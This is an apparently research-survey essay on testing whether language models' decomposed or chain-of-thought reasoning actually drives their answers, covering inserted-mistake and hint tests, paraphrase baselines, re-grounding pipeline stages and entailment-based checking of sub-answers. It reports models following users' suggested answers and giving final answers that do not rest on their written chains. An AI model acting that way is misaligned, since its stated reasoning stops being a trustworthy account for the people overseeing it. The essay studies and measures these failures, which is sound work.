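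Something similar may explain the odd results for chain-of-thought decomposition. The model sees the user's hint while writing its sub-answers, so the hint can shape them, and if the final answer follows the sub-answers closely, it follows the hint too. Strong dependence on the sub-answers would then help the method in the mistake test and hurt it in the hint test. To check this, one could compare the sub-answers written with and without the hint. If they differ, the hint acts through the chain, but if only the final answer changes, the hint affects it without going through the chain.

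Only the factored recomposition prompt tells the model to defer to the sub-answers, which is another way to make the final answer depend on them. Separating the effect of this instruction from that of decomposition would require using the same final prompt for all three methods. However, chain of thought and chain-of-thought decomposition do share a final prompt, and the rate of changed answers rises from 9.6% to 28.7% between them. The instruction could therefore explain only the further rise to 33.6% under factored decomposition.

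The format of the chain could account for part of the larger difference. A free-form chain usually ends by stating a conclusion, which gives the model a chance to recover from the mistake before it answers. For example, one corrupted chain includes the statement that seeing a full moon turns people into werewolves. Two steps later, the model writes that nothing special happens, and it keeps its original answer. The decomposed chains typically stop at the last sub-answer, with no concluding sentence. Testers could measure how much of the difference comes from later repairs by also asking for a final answer right after the altered step.

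Unstable answers are a problem for any test of this kind. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in medical questions and found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of 919 cases. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of the question, it changed 14.1% of its answers, which was not significantly different. Without the paraphrases for comparison, the 14.9% would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

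One recommendation is to compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. The share matters because on one task, the rate of changed answers rose from 6% when paraphrases changed 5% of the prompt to 14% when they changed 60%. Running the same prompt several times and subtracting the random variation isn't enough. In 24 comparisons on medical triage questions, 14 effects exceeded the random variation, but 12 of these disappeared when measured against the paraphrase baseline.

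For inserted mistakes, the corresponding measure would be

$$D = P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{mistake}) - P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{matched paraphrase}).$$

In the band chain, "Paramore was formed in 1990" contains a mistake, and "Paramore came together in 2004" is a paraphrase. The model should regenerate the later steps in both cases, because regeneration is partly random and can change the answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues didn't use a paraphrase baseline. If paraphrases had changed 14% of the answers in their test too, the mistakes would have accounted for only about half of the 28.7% of answers that changed with chain-of-thought decomposition.

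It also matters which answer the model changes to. When a question has more than two choices, a model that uses the altered sub-answer should switch to the choice that sub-answer implies, whereas an unstable model may switch to any of them. A tester can write down the implied answer beforehand and count only changes to that answer. This control adds nothing on yes/no questions, where the model can only switch to one other answer.

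An inserted mistake also has to be serious enough to affect the reasoning. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) rated mistakes from 0, for a change that doesn't interfere with the reasoning, to 3, for one that clearly supports a different choice. In 16 existing sets of corrupted chains, more than half of the mistakes were rated 0 or 1, and for most of the models that wrote the chains, fewer than 10% were rated 3. In one chain about wearing sandals in snow, a step was changed to say that snow is warm and sticky, but the next step still says that your feet will get cold and wet. These sets leave the later steps unchanged, which probably helps explain why they contain fewer serious mistakes than Radhakrishnan and colleagues estimated for their regenerated chains.

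A language model did the rating, and its scores correlated at 0.89 with a human annotator's. A standard measure of how much the text's meaning had changed didn't correlate with the human scores at all, since a large change in meaning can be irrelevant to the question. Le and colleagues suggest reporting both how often the answer changes after a strong edit and how often it stays the same after a weak one. An unstable model does well on the first measure and badly on the second.

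Training can produce this pattern. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) combined models tuned for a test that truncates the chain with models tuned for a test that replaces it with filler. The combined models generally improved on most of the tests but did worse than the original model when the chain was paraphrased.

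Accuracy also complicates the comparison, because models that can answer correctly without a chain tend to look unfaithful. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, studied a simple measure of unfaithfulness based on how often a model gives the same answer with a chain as without one. Weak models often scored high only because they tended to pick a particular letter. To correct for this, the researchers divided the score by how often a model picked the same letter after they shuffled the answer choices. The corrected score correlated strongly with accuracy ($R^2 = 0.74$, compared with 0.025 before the correction), so it is doubtful that the score measures faithfulness.

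Factored decomposition was less accurate than chain of thought, which could explain part of its greater sensitivity. Lower accuracy is less likely to explain the result for chain-of-thought decomposition, because its accuracy was within half a point of chain of thought's and a mistake changed its answers three times as often. I think this is the best evidence in the 2023 results that the question-and-answer format itself makes answers depend more on the text.

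Even a perfectly controlled test would penalise some good reasoning. A model that notices an inserted mistake and corrects it keeps its answer, so it counts as ignoring its chain. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to rely on their reasoning, found that 12% of chains contained a self-correction when training rewarded models for changing their answers after a mistake, compared with 18% when it rewarded only correct answers. It also found that rewards based on truncation led to shorter chains with less useful information, because truncation removes information as well as reasoning.

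### Later models

The closest later experiment is by Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule $C$ turns the intermediate answers $m$ into a final answer, so that every edit has one correct consequence. One task uses 178 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, each with one to seven yes/no sub-questions. The model answers these and gives a verdict $\hat{y}$. The researchers then flip sub-answers to produce an edited set $m^\star$ and ask for a new verdict $\hat{y}^\star$. To pass, the model has to follow the rule both times:

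$$\hat{y} = C(\hat{m}) \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{y}^\star = C(m^\star).$$

They tested 12 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with Qwen's reasoning mode switched off. On AVeriTeC, averaged over the 12 models, the first verdict matched the model's own sub-answers in 70% of cases, but only 46% passed both conditions. Falcon-3 7B scored highest, at 76%, and the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, scored 10%.

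The models got 82% of the AVeriTeC verdicts right on average without writing any sub-answers, so they often didn't need them to reach the verdict. On a chemistry task in which the model marks a student's answer against a rubric and adds up the points, models scored only about 27% without the rubric entries, and the strongest ones followed edits to the entries fairly well. On a task about predicting the output of short programs, the largest model's first answer matched its own written trace in 74% of cases, but it passed both conditions in only 16%. It could apparently work out the result from the code and disregard the edited trace. Dependence on a chain thus seems to come partly from the task, since a model is more likely to use its intermediate answers when it can't easily do without them.

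Somov and colleagues also had some of the models pass the intermediate answers to an external tool that applied the rule. On AVeriTeC, the gap between the match rate before the edit and the rate of matching both before and after fell to 3 points or less for every model tested. They take this to mean that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from models struggling to apply the rule. That is plausible for adding up a rubric, but the model also only has to copy the edited list into the tool, which makes the verdict depend on the sub-answers by design, like the program that compares two years.

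Stronger instructions had no consistent effect. Telling Qwen-3 8B to treat the intermediate answers as the ultimate truth raised its pass rate from 52% to 63% on the chemistry task but lowered it from 31% to 21% on AVeriTeC. The same instruction lowered Llama-3.1 8B's pass rate on the chemistry task and raised it on AVeriTeC. Telling a model to defer to the intermediate answers, as the factored recomposition prompt does, therefore doesn't guarantee that it will.

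These results show that listing sub-questions and their answers doesn't guarantee that the final answer depends on them. They don't settle whether decomposition still has the advantage over free-form chains that it had in 2023, because Somov and colleagues didn't compare the two. The models they tested are also well behind the best of 2026, and most of them don't write long chains of reasoning.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that cutting off the end of a reasoning model's chain generally disrupted answers less than inserting wrong information, especially in smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. When the inserted error was a plausible final value, models often copied it into their answer. A changed answer of that kind shows that the model read the last number, but not that it followed the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews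 some hint studies on reasoning models, which use a different test. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) mentions a warning that such studies can overstate unfaithfulness.

Developers can also train models to score better. *LIFT* (2025) roughly doubled models' scores for responding to edited reasoning on two sets of arithmetic problems, with no significant change in accuracy. It is less clear whether such training makes the chain a better account of the model's internal computation. In one case from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, training a model on the paraphrase test changed its score on a test of its parameters by only 0.002, with a confidence interval that included zero.

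### Correct answers with failed sub-questions

A simpler check, which predates current language models, requires no editing. If a system answers a hard question correctly but fails one of its sub-questions, it may have reached the answer by a shortcut. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, split 1,000 HotpotQA questions into two sub-questions each, checked the sub-questions by hand, and tested three of the best systems of the time on them.

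One question asks what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York police detective. A system correctly answered 1999. When asked which film this was, it chose *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. It could have found the year without identifying the film, by looking for a date near the band's name.

Depending on the system, 49.8% to 60.4% of the questions answered correctly had at least one failed sub-question. Some of these failures were only differences in wording, such as "1986 to 2013" for "from 1986 to 2013". Under a looser standard that accepts most such answers, the range falls to 38% to 49%.

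Not all of the remaining failures are evidence of shortcuts. The second sub-question always has the same answer as the original question, so a system that gets the original right has already found that answer. Yet by the strict standard, one system, DFGN, answered the original correctly but failed the second sub-question for 17.2% of all the questions. Unfamiliar wording is a more likely cause of these failures than a missing fact. The clearest sign of a shortcut is a wrong first sub-answer followed by correct second and final answers, which happened for about 18% of the questions with each system.

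Trivedi and colleagues tested for shortcuts by withholding passages. They call it disconnected reasoning when a system finds the answer without connecting the facts meant to support it. In their example, the question is which country gained independence in the year the Cold War began. One passage dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. A system can answer "India" just because no other passage contains a date of independence.

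For a question with two supporting passages, $f_1$ and $f_2$, the test works as follows:

1. Remove $f_1$ from the context, and record the system's answer $a_1$ and its confidence $s(a_1)$.
2. Put $f_1$ back, remove $f_2$, and record $a_2$ and $s(a_2)$.
3. Keep whichever answer has the higher confidence. If it is correct, the system could have answered the question without ever seeing both facts together.

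XLNet, a language model from 2019, had an F1 score of 71.9 on HotpotQA. Trivedi and colleagues estimated that it earned only 17.5 of those points by combining facts, about as many as a much simpler earlier system earned that way. To check their method, they trained a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time and so couldn't combine facts. As expected, this version scored almost the same with passages missing as it did normally.

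Such shortcuts are partly due to the dataset. *Generating Followup Questions for Interpretable Multi-hop Question Answering* (2020) cites an earlier estimate that only 27% of HotpotQA questions required several steps. Removing a fact that a question doesn't need shouldn't change the answer, so a tester has to establish that each sub-answer is necessary before counting an unchanged answer against the model.

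Memorised facts cause a similar problem. Trivedi and colleagues note that their test unfairly penalises a system that has memorised the missing fact and connects it correctly to the others. A current language model has almost certainly memorised when the Cold War began, so withholding that passage is less informative than it was for XLNet. Replacing the date with a false one is more informative, provided that another passage describes a country that became independent in the false year, because the memorised date and the altered one then lead to different answers.

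## Deciding how much each sub-question is shown

A separate prompt for each sub-question keeps a user's hint out of the sub-answers, but it also leaves out the rest of the question. Suppose someone asks whether The Shins had more members than Paramore in 2005, and the model writes the sub-question "How many members do The Shins have?" This makes sense on its own but leaves out the year. The model may correctly give today's number, and a source may support it, but the original question needs the number for 2005.

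A pipeline can include the original question in the input to all, some or none of its stages. Re-grounding means including it again in a later stage's input.

### What hiding the problem costs

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured this cost by changing what each stage could see and nothing else. They ran 21 open-weight models with 1 to 24 billion parameters on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM-Hard (school word problems made harder) and MATH-500 (competition problems), using 200 problems from each. The first stage of their main pipeline lists the quantities in the problem and what it asks for. Later stages turn the list into arithmetic and work out the answer. In the strict version, each of these stages sees only the previous stage's output. In the full version, each also sees the original problem, with the same instructions as before. The "decomposition tax"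 is the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{tax} = \text{acc}(\text{full}) - \text{acc}(\text{strict}).$$

In the main set of tests, gemma-3-12B had the largest tax, 40.5 points on MATH-500. The table compares it with the three newest models in the study.

| Model (MATH-500) | Strict | Full | Tax (points) | Single call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 40.5 | 79.5% |
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 37.0 | 86.5% |
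| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 22.5 | 81.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 10.0 | 71.0% |

Of the 20 models that ran the main pipeline with the same output limit, 17 had a tax clearly above zero on MATH-500 and 16 did on GSM-Hard. Where a single call beat the strict pipeline by more than 5 points, re-grounding every stage recovered a median of 63% of the gap. The single call still usually won, and the fully re-grounded main pipeline beat it in only 17 of 104 comparisons. Someone who only wants correct answers to such problems therefore has little reason to split them up without some other justification, such as getting steps that a person or a program can check.

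Re-grounding makes prompts longer, and the extra length might itself improve accuracy. To test this, Bu and colleagues gave three models a placebo on GSM-Hard, which was a copy of the problem with all but at most one word blanked out. The placebo contained at least 60% of the extra tokens and changed accuracy by −1.0, −0.5 and −1.0 points, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. Showing half of the words recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, and showing three quarters recovered between 15% and 40%. This is plausible for mathematics, where one missing condition can make a problem unsolvable. They didn't run the placebo test on MATH-500 or test whether the strict pipeline would improve if it could use the same number of extra tokens for more reasoning.

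The 40.5 points are a poor estimate of how much factored decomposition lowers performance. In the strict pipeline, no stage after the first receives the problem, not even the last, whereas factored decomposition shows the model the original question during recomposition. Each later stage of the strict pipeline also receives only the latest output, so the 40.5 points include the effect of withholding the earlier ones. The closest earlier figure is the 3.8-point gap between the two kinds of decomposition in the 2023 experiments, but those methods also differed in their number of calls.

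The researchers wrote the pipelines by hand, and the models are smaller than the best models of 2026. Both main benchmarks are mathematical. On one non-mathematical task, the tax was smaller in all four comparisons, but these covered only two models. For Qwen2.5-7B, for example, it fell from 27.0 to 7.5 points in one pipeline.

### What one stage leaves out

Much of the accuracy lost by splitting a problem into stages depends on what a single stage passes on. Suppose a jug holds 3 litres more than a bottle, and together they hold 7 litres. A stage that lists only the quantities might output "3 litres, 7 litres; find the volume of the jug". Both numbers are right, but the list doesn't show the next stage that 3 litres is a difference and 7 litres is a sum. The instruction in the main pipeline calls for this kind of list.

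Bu and colleagues tested a simple fix in a three-stage pipeline by asking one stage to also keep "every relationship stated between them". They also varied whether that stage wrote prose or a list. The table gives the accuracy loss in points for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500.

| What the stage has to keep | Prose | List |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantities and their relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

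For lists, adding the clause about relationships lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. With the clause, the jug example becomes "jug = bottle + 3, jug + bottle = 7", which is enough to work out that the jug holds 5 litres.

Part of this effect may come from an instruction poorly suited to the problems. When the researchers reworded the three-stage pipeline to avoid mathematical vocabulary such as "numerical quantities", the tax for a list without relationships fell by 11.5 to 35 points on each of seven models. Many competition problems depend on a shape or an equation, and an instruction to look for numbers may cause a stage to leave these out. In a separate four-stage pipeline, however, the tax remained on four of five models after a similar rewording.

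A sub-question can also drop a relationship, just as the one about The Shins dropped the year. Rewording that sub-question as "How many members did The Shins have in 2005?" restores the year without showing the rest of the original question. This is the least disruptive fix, because the answering prompt stays isolated.

### Where to show the problem again

If only one later stage can see the problem, one reason to choose the earliest is that everything after it depends on its output. Bu and colleagues tested this choice with a three-stage pipeline. The first stage restates the problem in full, the second condenses it into a list, and the third solves it, so the information disappears between the second and third stages.

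Re-grounding the third stage worked better than re-grounding the second for all seven models on both benchmarks. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, re-grounding the third stage alone raised accuracy by 23.5 points, almost as much as the 25.0 from re-grounding both, while re-grounding the second alone lowered it by 2.5. The second stage still has to output a condensed list, so most of the information it gets from the repeated problem doesn't reach the third. It is less clear why re-grounding the second stage alone lowered accuracy on MATH-500 for all seven models, by 0.5 to 7.0 points.

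When the first stage did the condensing instead, both later stages came after the information was lost, and re-grounding either one helped about equally. But a builder can't tell from the prompts alone which stage to re-ground. The researchers had predicted that a condensed message would hurt a stage limited to writing down an expression, but not one that could reason for itself. In a pipeline they built to test this on GSM-Hard, the reasoning stage gained more from seeing the problem with all four models. For gemma-3-12B, the reasoning stage gained 46.0 points and the expression-writing stage gained 9.0.

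*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) has a model solve each sub-problem without seeing the larger problem it came from. Each sub-problem's description therefore has to include all the data. If a reference to an earlier answer fails, the model may receive only "Reverse the following list:", with no list after it. A later merging stage shows the model the larger problem along with the sub-answers and prompts it to fix any mistakes.

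This is sensible for accuracy, but it complicates checking. If the merging stage corrects a sub-answer without recording the correction, the chain still contains the wrong sub-answer, and the final answer is not based on it. Prompting the merging stage to write each correction as a new step would at least allow the corrections to be checked.

### What comes back with the question

Later stages need the original question for its conditions, but the same text also contains any answer the user suggested. Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected a suggested answer to do less harm during recomposition than if it had shaped the sub-answers.

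An older experiment with a single model shows how a hint can return. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) gave Llama 2 70B trivia questions that included the user's opinion about the answer. The model first rewrote each prompt to remove the opinion, then answered from the rewritten version.

| What the model sees when it answers | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
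| Prompt with the opinion | 62.8% |
| Rewritten prompt and the original | 74.5% |
| Rewritten prompt only | 80.3% |
| Question that never had an opinion | 82.0% |

Showing the original prompt beside the rewritten one lowered the score by 5.8 points. The rewritten prompt usually contained everything needed to answer a short trivia question, so the original added little except the opinion. If a pipeline has lost necessary information, showing the original could help more than it harms.

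A second experiment is closer to factored decomposition because it isolates one answer and then shows it to a model that knows the biasing fact. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used 60 disputes, each told from both sides. A fresh copy of the model judged each dispute without knowing which side was the user's. The original model, which did know, then received this verdict and gave its own. GPT-4.1 followed the copy in 79% of cases, but more often when the verdict favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). The bias towards the user was much smaller than with instructions alone, but still statistically significant. The disputes have no answer key, so the experiment can't show whether accuracy changed.

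Neither experiment splits a question into sub-questions, and Bu and colleagues didn't add hints to their problems. The claim that re-grounding a decomposed chain would both restore accuracy and let a hint back in is therefore an inference. None of these studies measures both effects in one pipeline, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

Re-grounding can also make the final answer depend less on the earlier steps. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong intermediate result and a wrong answer into the first stage's output. With strict visibility, Qwen3-14B kept 37% of its usual accuracy on 120 GSM-Hard problems. When all three later stages could see the problem, it kept 69%. Showing them the problem protects against errors, but in a mistake test the recovery would count as ignoring the chain.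 Bu, Peng and colleagues call the repair "the single call in disguise", because a stage that sees the whole problem can solve it again from the beginning.

The re-grounded stages sometimes still used the earlier output. When Bu and colleagues replaced the faulty message with meaningless text of the same length, accuracy fell by 19.2 points on Qwen3-14B and rose by 24.2 on Phi-4. Both models were evidently still using the message, which on balance helped Qwen3-14B and misled Phi-4. There was no clear difference on the other two models.

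It may be possible to show the useful parts of the question and leave out the rest. *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which a main model delegates subtasks to other models. The main model passed on either no context, all of it, or only the parts it selected as relevant. On 50 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, the reported success rates were 86%, 84% and 96%, respectively. However, the results by difficulty level imply 84%, 84% and 92%, which would mean that the system solved only four more tasks with selected context than with either alternative. The main model has also seen any hint in the question and may pass it on.

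Models don't remove such information reliably either. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 to ignore a person's race and gender, the prompts it wrote for its blinded copy never stated the person's race or gender outright, but a third still contained gendered pronouns. If the tester knows exactly where the hint is, a program can delete it more reliably.

### Choosing what to show

The evidence suggests measuring the loss first and showing the question only where it helps. The following procedure uses the same questions and the same model throughout.

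1. Decide whether to split the question at all. Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA*, found that splitting every question about an image lowered accuracy, while splitting only those that the model had answered with low confidence raised it. If the purpose is to produce steps for checking, it may still be worth splitting the easy questions.

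2. Measure accuracy with each later stage isolated, with every stage re-grounded, and with a single call. The first two show how much hiding the question costs. With 200 questions, a difference of less than about 5.5 points is hard to distinguish from noise, and if the loss is that small there is little reason to give up isolation.

3. If the loss is larger, repair the text that passes between stages. Put missing dates and conditions into the sub-questions, ask for relationships as well as quantities, and measure again.

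4. Re-ground one stage at a time, starting with the stage after the suspected loss. The gain from stage $i$ is $\text{acc}(g_i) - \text{acc}(\text{strict})$, where $g_i$ is the pipeline in which only that stage sees the question again. Keep the smallest change that recovers most of the accuracy. In factored decomposition the last stage already sees the question, so the stages to test are the prompts that answer the sub-questions.

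5. Repeat the hint test on both the isolated and the re-grounded version. Add a wrong suggested answer to each question and calculate

$$B = P(\text{suggested answer} \mid \text{hint}) - P(\text{suggested answer} \mid \text{no hint}).$$

The fall in accuracy is a misleading measure of a hint's effect. The strict gemma-3-12B pipeline gets 15.0% of MATH-500 right, so a hint can lower its accuracy by at most 15 points, while the re-grounded version's accuracy can fall by up to 55.5. $B$ instead measures how often the hint moves the model to the suggested answer, whatever the accuracy was before.

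6. If $B$ rises after re-grounding, try showing that stage a version of the question without the hint, and run both tests again. Repeat the mistake test as well. If the hint still gets through, the choice depends on the use. A tool for exam problems may seldom meet a user's opinion and can accept a higher $B$ for better accuracy, whereas a fact-checking tool whose users often state what they believe probably should not.

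## Checking a sub-answer against a source with an entailment classifier

A model that sees enough of the question can still get a sub-answer wrong, or answer correctly from memory when the source doesn't contain the answer. An entailment classifier can check one sub-answer at a time against the source. The classifier is easy to run, but choosing two suitable texts to give it and interpreting its output are harder.

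### From a sub-answer to a verdict

For the first sub-answer in the band chain, the check works as follows:

1. Turn the question and answer into a statement. "When were The Shins formed?" and "1996" become "The Shins were formed in 1996".
2. Decontextualise both texts, which means rewriting each so that it makes sense on its own. If the source sentence is "The band formed in Albuquerque in 1996", "The band" becomes "The Shins".
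3. Choose how much of the source to use as the premise: one sentence, a passage or the whole document.
4. Give the classifier the source text as the premise and the statement as the hypothesis. It outputs probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction that add up to 1, such as 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01.
5. If there are several premises, combine their results, usually by keeping the highest entailment probability.
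6. Compare the result with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, this sub-answer passes.

Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, built a pipeline of this kind to check a question-answering system's answers. On a reading-comprehension dataset, an off-the-shelf NLI model accepted 82.5% of the correct answers and rejected 78.5% of the answers to questions that the passage couldn't answer. They examined 300 errors made by a version with extra training and traced only 18 to the first two steps.

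In one of those 18 errors, the question was how old the US vice president is, and the system answered "Mike Pence". The converter produced "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States", which a source could support even though it doesn't answer the question. A checker should therefore confirm that the statement still answers the sub-question. In another error, the source sentence began "The work, which is attributed to" Sun Tzu. The rewriting model didn't replace "The work" with the book's title, so the classifier rejected the correct statement that Sun Tzu wrote *The Art of War*.

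If the sub-question stands alone, the statement already contains the names it needs, and the source sentence is more likely to need rewriting. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small fact-checking models, tested how much rewriting the statements helps. GPT-4 changed between 11% and 57% of them, depending on the dataset, but none of the eight checkers tested became more accurate on average. *MiniCheck* suggests this is because someone had already matched each source to its statement, so the checkers could often infer what a pronoun referred to. Rewriting probably matters more when a program still has to find the passage.

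A search can also return a passage about the wrong entity. For example, it might find a page about Flake Music, James Mercer's earlier band, that says "The band had been active in Albuquerque since 1992". Unless "The band" is replaced with "Flake Music", this seems to contradict the correct date for The Shins. Dixit and Pandey (2026), in *R2VC*, analysed 250 errors of a fact-checking pipeline and found that retrieval failures, especially evidence about the wrong entity, were the main problem.

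The statement should also leave out opening phrases such as "Based on the provided context". Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found in *Trustworthy RAG* that these phrases lowered the entailment probability even for correct answers.

### Training data and long sources

A classifier learns what counts as support from its training examples. Bowman and colleagues' examples are photo captions, which have little in common with the encyclopedia pages and reports that people usually check sub-answers against. A later dataset, MNLI, covers several genres of text. For VitaminC, annotators took a Wikipedia sentence before and after a factual edit and wrote a claim that one version supported and the other refuted. Both versions have the same topic, so a model has to detect the detail that changed, such as 1996 becoming 1992, to label them correctly.

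*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) compared these datasets on six collections of news summaries that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the article. With models of similar size, balanced accuracy was 66.6% after training on captions, 70.9% on MNLI, 71.1% on VitaminC, and 72.1% on MNLI and VitaminC together.

Most NLI datasets pair single sentences, so a classifier may do badly when the premise is a long document. In one example from Laban and colleagues, a three-sentence summary ends with a sentence that the article doesn't support. When the classifier received the whole article and the whole summary, it gave a 0.91 probability of entailment. Their method, SummaC, instead scores every article sentence against every summary sentence. In this table from the same example, each number is an entailment probability:

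| Article sentence | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler version of SummaC keeps the highest number in each column, here 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the unsupported sentence is easy to see. It then averages the three to get 0.67 for the summary. A sub-answer written as one statement has only one column, so its score is just the maximum:

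$$s(h) = \max_i P(\text{entailment} \mid d_i, h),$$

where $h$ is the statement and $d_1, d_2, \dots$ are the sentences of the source.

How much this splitting helps depends on the training data. The next table gives balanced accuracy when the hypothesis is one summary sentence and the premise varies in length.

| Premise | Trained on MNLI | Trained on MNLI and VitaminC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole document | 57.4% | 73.1% |
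| Paragraph | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Two sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| One sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |

Splitting the document raises accuracy by about 13 points for the model trained only on MNLI but doesn't help the other model. Splitting seems to help mainly when a classifier can't handle long premises.

Taking the maximum also makes errors more likely with longer sources, because every extra sentence is another chance of an accidental high score. If each irrelevant sentence had a 1% chance of wrongly passing a statement, and these errors were independent, an unsupported statement would pass about 39% of the time against a source with 50 irrelevant sentences. A second version of SummaC reduces this problem by learning a score from the whole distribution of probabilities in a column. This raised balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4%, but made it harder to trace a score back to a sentence.

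### Asking a question instead

Another way to check "The Shins were formed in 1996" is to have a model answer "When were The Shins formed?" from the source alone, then compare its answer with 1996. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) did this with automatically generated questions in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to dialogue in *Q²* and compared the two answers with an NLI model, so that answers in different words could still match. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) improved the components in *QAFactEval* and beat the best entailment method of the time on Laban and colleagues' benchmark.

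Wang and colleagues saw another advantage in these methods, that the questions indicate which words of a summary are wrong. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) tested this on three sets of summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words. QAFactEval and a similar method, QuestEval, were worse at locating errors on all three sets than a trivial rule that accepts any word that appears in the source.

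The main reason is that questions written from a false statement can contain its errors. In Kamoi and colleagues' example, a summary says someone has collected matchbox labels for 15 years, but the source mentions the labels and not the 15 years. To check the labels, the program generates the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" An accurate model finds no answer in the source, so the program marks "matchbox labels", the correct part, as the error. On one dataset, 93% of QAFactEval's questions about faulty summaries included a detail missing from the source.

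Shorter questions avoid some of these errors but can be ambiguous. "Where was there heavy rain?" has one answer in a summary that mentions only Cambridgeshire, but the source also reports heavy rain in Norfolk and Lincolnshire. Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions of different lengths, and these located errors no better than automatically generated ones. Choosing the best length for each question would have helped, but that requires knowing in advance where the errors are.

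This criticism is less serious for a decomposed chain, because the sub-question already exists and a short sub-answer usually contains only one fact that could be wrong. But a sub-question can still carry an error from an earlier step. If an earlier sub-answer wrongly gives 1992 as the year The Shins formed, the next sub-question may be which album they released first after forming in 1992. A source that says they formed in 1996 may not seem to answer that question, and the checker could then reject the right album.

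Kamoi and colleagues recommend entailment over question-based methods. They argue that a question specific enough to be unambiguous, together with its answer, contains nearly the whole statement, so checking it is already a weak form of entailment. I agree for the main check, partly because entailment is faster. In Laban and colleagues' speed test, SummaC processed about 430 documents a minute, compared with 20 to 40 for the question-based methods. Questions may still be useful as a second check.

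### Choosing a checker

*TRUE* (2022) compared the main approaches on 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue, fact-checking claims and paraphrases. It reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a checker scores a randomly chosen supported text above an unsupported one. Random guessing gives 50%. Excluding two datasets that overlapped with SummaC's training data, T5-11B, a model with 11 billion parameters trained on NLI data, averaged 81.5%, SummaC 81.4% and Q² 80.7%. Averaging the three methods' scores raised the result to 86.0%, so their errors differ to some extent. Of 100 randomly chosen examples, 10 had annotation errors.

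T5-11B did well on difficult training examples from the ANLI dataset, but larger models still need suitable data. *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024) found that T5-11B averaged 85.8% on the same benchmark with general synthetic NLI data and 88.1% with synthetic data made for checking factual consistency.

MiniCheck's training data resembles the task even more closely. GPT-3.5 splits a statement into facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. For "The Shins formed before Paramore", one sentence could give the date the Shins formed and the other the date Paramore formed. GPT-4 then writes a document containing all the sentences. Leaving out one of the sentences produces a similar document that no longer supports the statement. A second method starts from real documents and removes their sentences one at a time.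 The final training set has about 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from ANLI.

The table shows results on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of ten datasets on which *MiniCheck* compared the checkers. Language models generated most of its statements. The cost covers checking the whole test set of about 13,000 statements, at $0.80 per hour of GPU time or at 2024 prices for the prompted models.

| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
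| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5 trained on mixed NLI data | 11 billion | 61.0% | $7.39 |
| QAFactEval | 1.4 billion | 66.5% | $1.87 |
| SummaC, simpler version | 60 million | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| MiniCheck, based on DeBERTa | 355 million | 72.6% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck, based on Flan-T5 | 770 million | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | not public | 69.6% | $4.75 |
| GPT-4, prompted | not public | 75.3% | $107 |

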